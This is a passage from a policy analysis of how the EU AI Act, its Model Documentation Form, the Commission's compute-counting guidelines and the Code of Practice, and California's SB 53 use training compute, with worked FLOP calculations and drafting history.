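A national authority could use the energy figure to narrow down the training compute. Suppose the description of the measurement method showed that the hypothetical developer used H100 chips drawing 1.4 kilowatts each. If the authority guessed that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of their peak speed, 2.3 × 10^4 MWh would correspond to between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25 operations. This is much more precise than an order-of-magnitude figure, although it depends on guesses about the hardware.

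The inference field covers the computation used to run a trained model and produce outputs. The provider chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, reports how many operations it takes, and describes the task and the hardware. According to a footnote, the field is part of the energy consumption documentation that Annex XI requires. Energy use during inference depends on more than the model, so the field is limited to computation. The figure could also help the AI Office estimate active parameters. Because providers can choose different tasks, their totals are comparable only after adjustment, such as dividing by the number of tokens generated.

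### The free-text fields

Several fields ask for a written description, usually with a recommended length. Five of them concern the following aspects of training and data:

- the main stages of training, the methods used and what each stage optimizes for (400 words)
- why the developer made its key choices in training (200 words)
- how it obtained and selected its data, including any models it used to generate synthetic data (300 words)
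- how it processed the data, for example by removing advertisements (300 words)
- how it looked for unsuitable sources, such as illegal content and unlawfully processed personal data (400 words)

Downstream providers receive the description of data processing but not the other four. The AI Office and national authorities receive all five.

These fields may contain facts that help predict capability. For example, the Form's sample answer on training describes a model that learns to predict the next word in one pass over a large body of text, followed by ten passes over data on human preferences. The ten passes mean that the developer repeated some of its data. But the sample does not give the number of tokens or operations in either stage, and another provider could omit the number of passes.

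The form recommends 20 words on architecture, which is enough to identify a model as a mixture-of-experts transformer but leaves little room for detail. Developers can add more in a separate field of about 100 words on the model's main design choices. These lengths are only suggestions, so the amount of detail may vary considerably between developers.

### What the Form leaves out

The Form has no dedicated field for several figures that would help an authority relate a model's inputs to its performance.

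**Active parameters.** A mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion total parameters and 50 billion active ones would have the same entry for model size as a dense model with 1 trillion parameters. The dense model would use about 20 times as much compute per token.

**Compute by training stage.** Providers enter a single total for training compute. A model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would have the same entry as one with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training alone. Providers could give the breakdown by stage in the written description of training, but they do not have to.

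**Unique and repeated data.** The data field records the size of the dataset, which is not always the number of tokens processed in training. If a developer trains a model on a 5-trillion-token dataset four times over, the model processes 20 trillion tokens. Putting 5 trillion into C ≈ 6PD would give a quarter of the compute used. For a dense model, a large gap between this estimate and the declared compute might reveal the repetition, but for a mixture-of-experts model the gap could also come from inactive parameters.

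Developers normally monitor loss throughout pre-training, so the final loss should be easy to report. To make the values comparable between companies, the field would need to require everyone to measure loss on the same text, in a unit that does not depend on how they split the text into tokens.

**Benchmark scores.** The Form has no field for test results, even though Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the model's evaluation results. The Code's separate safety and security chapter covers additional documentation for systemic-risk models, but the Form has no equivalent place for other models' results. Oliver and Bommasani warn that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, so a provider may still need to document its evaluations elsewhere.

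The AI Office can ask a signatory for additional information that it needs for its work, so it could request the number of active parameters or a breakdown of compute by stage. But the Form does not require developers to record these figures in advance, and developers might calculate them in different ways.

### How the fields changed during drafting

Earlier drafts of the Code required more detail. The Commission announced the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). An early draft described by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin covered total and active parameters, with the number of layers as an extra item for the AI Office.

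The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept the requirement to report total and active parameter counts to both the AI Office and downstream providers. It also required the share of data from each source, such as web crawling or licensed collections. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025 according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, dropped active parameters and data shares and introduced the Form.

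| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Required | No field | No field |
| Data size | A number for each type of data, with shares by source | Two significant figures | Two significant figures for the AI Office; one for national authorities |
| Training compute | A number, with no set precision | Two significant figures | Two significant figures for the AI Office; order of magnitude for national authorities |
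| Hardware and training time | Number and type of chips; wall-clock and hardware time | Wall-clock and hardware days | Wall-clock and hardware days for the AI Office; a range for national authorities |
| Departures from standard architecture | Required | Only for systemic-risk models | No field |
| Test results | All tests and results | Only for systemic-risk models, unless reported elsewhere | No field |

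*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver and Bommasani, included a separate block of questions for systemic-risk models about evaluations and their results, adversarial testing, fine-tuning and other adaptations, and how software components fit together. The final Code moved these topics to the safety and security chapter. The AI Office may therefore have to combine two sets of documents to compare a model's inputs with its test results.

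The final Code also shortened how long providers must keep records. The ten-year period begins when the provider places the model on the market, whereas in the third draft it began when the provider withdrew the model. Under the draft wording, a provider that sold a model for five years would have had to keep records for 15 years.

#### Industry requests

Some of these changes match requests in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a comment filed in the German parliament's lobby register. It argued that several fields went beyond the Act and exposed trade secrets without a clear benefit for regulation. It asked the drafters to:

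- replace the question about departures from standard architecture with one about design choices that affect the model's behavior
- accept ranges instead of exact figures for data size
- remove the question about methods and models for generating synthetic data
- remove inference compute, because the Act in its view covered only compute used in development

The final Form drops the architecture question but keeps the questions about synthetic data and inference compute. It gives national authorities a less precise figure for data size but still requires two significant figures for the AI Office. These outcomes only partly match the comment's requests, and they don't show that the comment caused any of the changes.

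The argument about trade secrets is stronger for a new architecture or a recipe for synthetic data, which could help a competitor, than for a total parameter count. The count reveals much less, and the AI Office has to keep it confidential anyway.

### Access and enforcement

A completed Form normally stays with the provider. The AI Office can request parts of it for its own work or on behalf of a national authority. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for the task. The provider must answer within the period set in the request.

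A national authority might need the information to check a high-risk AI system, such as one used in recruitment, if the company that built the system did not develop the underlying model. The authority has to request the information through the AI Office and receives only the entries intended for national authorities.

Article 78 of the Act requires all recipients to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and to secure it against cyberattacks. The AI Office could use the figures internally but could not simply publish a table of them for researchers. It could build its own collection by requesting Forms from many developers, but it would have to justify each item as necessary for one of its tasks. It is unclear whether a general study of how compute relates to capability would qualify.

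Signatories should give downstream providers the entries meant for them without waiting to be asked, and must publish contact details for further requests. A downstream provider can request more information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. The signatory normally has 14 days to respond, but can still protect its trade secrets.

The public has no right to see the Form. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) took part in the drafting and objected that the third draft made only contact details public. The final Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing more of the information.

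The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, 2025). A provider that failed to prepare its documentation during that first year was still breaking the law.

### The public summary of training content

The summary of training content is the only document that Article 53 requires every provider, including providers of open-source models, to publish. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

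The summary covers data from all stages of training, including fine-tuning. Providers must publish it on their website by the time they place the model on the EU market. If further training on new data changes the summary, they must update it, normally every six months and sooner for major changes. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish it. Providers that fail to comply risk a fine of up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

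Much of the template deals with where the data came from. Providers must name large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data used for a given type of content. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected data from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can limit the list to the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a provider used another company's general-purpose model to create synthetic data, it must name that model.

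The amount of data, by contrast, appears only in three very broad ranges:

| Type of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

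Providers can also give an approximate size in another unit. They may leave dynamic datasets out of the estimate. The European Commission says it chose broad ranges, and did not require the exact mix of sources, to protect information about how developers select data and train models.

The middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000. Gopher and Chinchilla both fall within it, so their summaries would not have shown that they were trained on different amounts of data. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the corrected formula predicts losses that differ by about 1.03 between the two ends of this range, or 40 times the predicted gap between the two models.

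The highest token range is no more informative for large models. Judging by its parameter count and estimated compute, Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and it would have the same entry as a model trained on 100 trillion.

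## EU notification, compute counting and forecasts for the largest models

A provider normally gives the AI Office its Model Documentation Form only on request. But when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or the provider knows that it will, the provider must notify the European Commission without being asked and report the compute figure.

The AI Act gives little detail on how to count that compute, so the European Commission addressed this in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

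### The presumption in Article 51

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, even if the model is below the compute threshold.

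Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this figure, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through delegated acts. Until it adds any, compute is the only measurement that makes a notice compulsory.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties begin when the model meets the legal condition, whether or not the provider has sent its notice.

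### The two-week notice

Article 52 requires notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers reserve chips for a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate.

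If a developer calculates on 1 March that a run planned for May will use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its EU notice is due by 15 March, before the run begins. The quarterly schedule in the 2024 US proposal would not always have required notice that early.

A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as work on one model, even after release. For example, a company could release a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a year later plan another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would require a notice, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

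The notice must show that the model meets the condition. The Commission asks in particular for:

- the estimated compute that triggered the duty, in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information

EU notification rules do not require every provider to report parameters, tokens, a breakdown by training stage or test scores. The AI Office has a dedicated contact address for notices and offers practical guidance on them, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

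If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider. The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that had already trained such a model by then, or were training or planning one, had two weeks to report it if it was for release after that date.

### What counts as training compute

Recital 111 of the Act says that cumulative compute covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what to include and exclude, and warns that the exclusions may change with the technology.

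| Activity | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training the models whose weights the developer merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
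| Training a parent model for distillation | Not required |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Not required |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not required |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | Not required |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not required |

The rule on discarded data can decide whether a model is over the threshold. Training a dense model with 280 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer produced part of that data by generating 10 trillion tokens with another model, which has 100 billion parameters, and keeping the best tenth. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, and the developer must notify. If the developer could count only the tokens it kept, the total would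 be 8.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

Developers need not count the compute used in failed experiments, because these improve the model only through what people learn from them. For example, a developer that tries a method of generating data, dislikes the results and discards them all need not count the compute used to generate them. But if it generates 100 samples and trains on even ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

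The counting examples do not mention reinforcement learning by name. Compute used to update the model's parameters clearly counts. Compute used to generate the model's answers for its own training probably counts too, because those answers are private data that contribute to its capabilities. The developer can, however, leave out compute used to train a separate reward model that scores the answers.

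#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, called the parent. The new model can acquire some of the parent's abilities with much less compute, and the new model's total excludes the compute used to train the parent.

For example, a parent model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, might generate 5 trillion tokens of training data for a new model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the new model on 10 trillion tokens, including those from the parent, adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the 10^25 FLOP threshold, even though the parent's training compute was five times the threshold. If the developer had instead built the new model from the parent's weights, the parent's 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted toward the total.

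#### Two definitions of training compute

For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. However, every provider must use the broader cumulative count to check the 10^25 threshold.

The difference could affect the compute field in the Model Documentation Form, which does not specify which stages to include. If providers use the guidelines' definitions in the form, figures for models just below and just above the threshold will measure different things. Comparing them would require knowing how much compute went into synthetic data.

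### Estimating the amount

Providers can choose their own method of estimating compute, as long as they believe the true amount is within 30% of the figure they report. A reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is acceptable if the true amount is between about 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25, so the second significant figure adds little information. The Commission allows this margin partly because a provider may have to make its estimate before training ends, when some inputs are only planned. Providers should record their assumptions, method and uncertainty.

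One approach is to count operations from the model's design. For large dense language models, the shortcut is C ≈ 6PD, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Repeated data counts each time the model processes it. In the Commission's example, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens 164 times. The model processed about 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the guidelines give 1.5 × 10^23). Counting the dataset only once would give less than 10^21.

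The other approach starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. If it uses several types of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

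The Commission applies the formula to a language model with 1 billion parameters. The developer had reported 370,000 hours of work on H100 chips:

1. The product N × L is 370,000 × 3,600, or about 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds.
2. Multiplying by a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second gives 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP, the most the chips could have performed.
3. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training compute is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines give 6.5 × 10^23.

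With a utilisation of 40%, the compute estimate would be 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer can measure utilisation during the run, but an outsider has to guess it.

All operations count equally toward the total, whatever their numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation adds as much as a 16-bit one. Chips have a higher peak speed at 8-bit precision than at 16-bit, so developers using the hardware formula have to use the peak speed for the precision they trained at.

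Two providers acting in good faith could report different totals for identical training runs. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. If they recalculate everything, they add 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, an increase of a third. The Commission neither requires nor forbids counting this extra work, and a utilisation figure may already include it. The difference would show in the notice's description of the method.

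### The lower threshold of 10^23

The duties in Article 53, including documentation, apply only to general-purpose models, so the Commission also needed a simple test for generality. Under its indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

The compute figure is based on a passage in the Act that treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission preferred compute to separate limits for parameters and data because compute combines both in one number. The Commission then looked at eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

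An earlier consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains that its earlier examples included several models that universities and non-profits had trained only for research. It removed them because it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP, produces text and exceeds the limit, but it is not a general-purpose model because it performs a narrow set of tasks. A model below the limit is still a general-purpose model if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in future.

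### Modified models

The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The limit is relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute when a model has more parameters. A fixed limit would allow much more retraining of a small model than of a large one. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use enough compute to reach the limit, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

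Companies that do not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original model took should instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. For an original above 10^25 FLOP, this fallback is always stricter than the normal test. For example, if the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the fallback limit. Downstream providers may often need the fallback because the Model Documentation Form does not give them the training compute.

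If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modification exceeds the compute limit, the modified model is also presumed to carry systemic risk, and the new provider must send its own notice. The figure to report appears to be the compute used for the modification, since that amount triggers the duty.

A modification can also push a smaller model over the threshold. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24. The addition is more than a third of the original compute, so the company becomes a provider. The compute used to train the original weights also counts, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the company must notify the Commission.

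### Contesting the classification

Under Article 52(2), a provider can argue in its notice that its model, despite exceeding the threshold, exceptionally does not present systemic risks, and it must provide the evidence. The usual argument would be that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A provider can also argue that a model with such capabilities still presents no systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept existing or planned safety measures as a reason because, in its view, a model that needs them still poses the risks.

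#### What the provider should submit

A provider who disputes the model's capabilities should include in its notice what it then knows about them. The European Commission mentions actual or forecast benchmark results, and gives scaling analyses as an example of a forecasting method. In a scaling analysis, a developer might train and test smaller models, fit a curve to their scores and extend it to the planned amount of compute. If the notice is due before training, the developer can offer only a forecast.

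The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to add anything else that may affect capabilities. Its examples are:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the developer selected and processed the data
- the training techniques
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- the tools the model is expected to use
- the expected context length, which is the amount of input the model can handle at once

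These are largely the facts needed to predict a model's performance from its design and training. The EU thus asks for capability prediction in a compute notice, but only from a provider who disputes the classification. Other providers need to send only the compute figure and the method.

Parameter and token counts matter because two models trained with the same compute can have different predicted losses. For example, one developer might plan a dense model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, and another might plan one with 30 billion parameters and 60 trillion tokens. Both runs use 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, so both developers would report 1.1 × 10^25 in their notices. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.910 for the larger model and 1.946 for the smaller one. This gap of 0.035 is wider than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The second developer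 could use its parameter and token counts to argue that compute overstates its model's abilities. However, 2,000 tokens per parameter is far outside the range used to fit the formula, and the Commission would also want evidence from tests.

The guidelines leave the quality of the forecast largely to the provider. They do not name benchmarks, set a minimum size for the smaller models or explain how to express uncertainty. A provider who contests its model's classification benefits from a low forecast. Because only providers who consider their models weak for their compute have a reason to submit a forecast, the forecasts would be a poor sample for studying how compute relates to capability in general.

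#### How the Commission decides

The Commission asks whether the arguments are well enough supported to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and whether that amount suggests the model is among the most advanced. It also weighs other evidence of capability, including forecast or achieved benchmark scores.

A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so the standard rises as the field advances. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the leaders when the threshold was set but well behind them a few years later. Its compute would still trigger a notice, but its provider would have a better chance of rebutting the presumption.

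Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply in the meantime. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition, while an acceptance ends them only when the provider learns of it.

Acceptance is also conditional, because the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or if it discovers that its information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A developer whose finished model scored far above the forecast would probably have to notify the Commission again, and the Commission could then reverse its decision. The Commission could also designate the model later on other grounds. If the Commission designates a model for having equivalent capabilities or impact, the provider must wait at least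 six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

### The Safety and Security chapter

Providers of systemic-risk models can follow the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter to show that they meet their additional duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for companies that sign it. Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it assesses and limits risk across its models, and a Model Report for each model.

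#### Evaluations during training

Signatories must run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at suitable points throughout a model's life. They choose these trigger points themselves and must describe and justify them in the Framework. The chapter gives training compute as one example of how to define them, along with time, stages of development, user access, inference compute and affordances (what the model's setting lets it do, such as using tools).

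A signatory can therefore comply without tying its tests to compute, for instance by testing every month. The chapter sets no compute interval for signatories that do. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* quotes more specific wording, apparently from an earlier draft, which gives "every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute" as an example. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Without such improvements, a developer that started at 10^24 FLOP and tested at each fourfold increase would test at 4 × 10^24, 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25. The magazine was concerned that finding out what a model can do now takes more time and compute, which makes each additional test point more burdensome.

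Test results from these points could show how a model's abilities grow with compute. But signatories do not have to choose points suited to measuring this, or run the same tests at each one.

Before placing a model on the market, they must complete a full risk assessment whatever the lighter tests found.

#### Forecasts of higher risk tiers

Signatories must always address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they divide the level of risk into measurable tiers. They must define the tiers by what models can do, though they may add other measures. They must also include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

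The signatory must then estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts produced with other companies. The signatory has to justify each estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

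All signatories with systemic-risk models must make this kind of prediction, including those that accept their classification. The forecast in a contested notice is different because it concerns the expected performance of one particular model. Here, a signatory predicts when one of its models will reach the next tier, and it may not have designed that model yet. It may base the prediction on planned compute but does not have to. Samwald and colleagues mention forecasts of compute use, algorithmic efficiency and data availability only as one possible source of background information for the risk analysis.

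The AI Office could receive these estimates while the model is still training, if the signatory notifies the Commission before training starts. A signatory must approve its Framework no later than four weeks after that notice and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Once the model is on the market, the signatory must review the Framework at least every 12 months.

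#### Comparison with reference models

A signatory can avoid some of the work by showing that its model is at least as safe as an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The earlier model must have reached the market before the chapter was published or have passed a full risk assessment that the signatory reported to the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about that model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that companies know enough about their own models, but it extends this assumption to another company's model only if they have everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.

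The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on every relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. Small gains that do not materially increase the risk are acceptable.
- No known difference in architecture, capabilities, safety measures or other characteristics is likely to increase the risk materially.

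These conditions don't include compute, so a new model trained with half the reference model's compute would fail them if it scored materially higher on a relevant test, while one trained with twice as much could pass. The signatory must also leave a wide enough safety margin to allow for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

A successful comparison for a given risk exempts the signatory from giving outside evaluators free access to the model to study that risk after release. If the comparison succeeds for every identified risk, the signatory also does not have to update its Model Report every six months.

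#### The Model Report

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. The Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risk landscape.

The full report has to contain:

- a high-level description of the architecture, capabilities, training method and training data, and how they differ from those of the company's other models
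- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, its safety margins, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the methods, the scoring and any comparison with human performance
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safety and security measures, and available reports by outside evaluators
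- a high-level outlook for the next six months, covering the techniques and resources the company intends to use to develop the model further, and how future models may differ in capabilities and behaviour

Every signatory must also provide a second forecast, the outlook, but a written description is enough. A company could predict better programming performance without estimating a score or disclosing how much compute it will use.

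The report must also cover developments that materially change the risks, and one example given is a scaling law that suggests a new way to improve capabilities. This includes scaling laws for compute used while a model generates answers, as well as for compute used in training. A company that discovered a new relationship of this kind might have to describe it, but the familiar curve it used to plan its pre-training would not normally qualify.

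The chapter does not require the report to include compute, parameter or token figures. The AI Office already has the compute figure from the notice and can request the others through the Model Documentation Form. For a systemic-risk model, it can therefore examine training inputs alongside detailed test results, which it could not do with the Form alone. Scores from different companies would be hard to compare, as with the red-team results in the US proposal.

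For their most capable models, signatories must normally update the report at least every six months. They must do so sooner if further post-training, new tools or more inference compute could undermine their case that the risks are acceptable. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The 10^25 FLOP threshold, the guidelines and the Code appear to have remained unchanged through November 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but the provisions on general-purpose models continue as planned, according to a legal update on Mondaq. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) confirms that these provisions apply. Another Mondaq update, *EU AI Act News*, dates the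 guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025 rather than evidence of a new version.

The Commission has begun checking how companies apply the safety rules. In late August 2026 it sent requests for information, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean a company broke the law.

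The chapter's drafters said in a statement in *AI Act Documents* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. They warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon no longer fit that purpose. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

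The European Commission accepts in its published FAQ that it must adjust the threshold when technological developments require it. A higher threshold would bring the presumption closer to the Act's definition, but frequent changes would make it harder for companies to plan. If the threshold stays where it is, providers of models well behind the leaders will have to accept the additional duties or contest them model by model, with benchmark results and forecasts.

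## California's frontier transparency law and the later New York and Illinois laws

California uses training compute to decide which AI developers must publish safety information, but does not require them to disclose the compute figure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

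### Which models and companies SB 53 covers

*California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the threshold that the 2023 US executive order introduced. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A developer therefore can't stay under the limit by treating pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate runs.

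A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training a model and intends to use enough compute for it to qualify as one. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and only they face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

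#### Gaps in the compute count

SB 53 gives no method for estimating compute. It has no equivalent of the European Commission's 30% error margin, or of the note in the 2024 federal proposal that a multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations. It also does not mention synthetic data, so a developer in California could argue that generating data is not training. In the EU, a developer must count the compute it uses to generate private training data.

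The wording is also unclear about companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 appears to make the modified model a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. Neither company did, so the law would probably apply to neither. Under the EU guidelines, by contrast, a company in a similar position may have to notify the Commission.

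#### How many models exceed the limit

Brookings wrote that no existing model met the threshold of 10^26 operations and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That overstates the gap, since training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 operations, or two-fifths of the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models above 10^26 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

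### What developers must publish

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must contain:

- the developer's website address
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the types of output it supports, such as text or images
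- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of these seven items is training compute, a parameter count or information about training data. The report does not even have to state that the model's training compute exceeded 10^26 operations.

Brookings and *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) both say the report summarizes the model's capabilities, but the statute does not list capabilities among the seven required items. For a smaller frontier developer, the report contains only those seven items.

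#### What large developers must add

Large frontier developers must also summarize:

- their assessments of catastrophic risks from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow their own safety framework

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

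Each large developer must publish a separate safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. In it, the developer explains how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers set these thresholds themselves, although the state sets the compute limit that brings a company under the law.

Assessment results can reveal more about a model's dangerous abilities than its parameter count can. But the law does not specify which tests to run, how to score them or how long a summary should be. One developer could publish detailed scores and another a paragraph concluding that the risk is low, and the law does not require the figures readers would need to compare the two.

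SB 53 requires summaries of test results but no information about a model's inputs, while the EU's Model Documentation Form does the reverse.

#### Redactions

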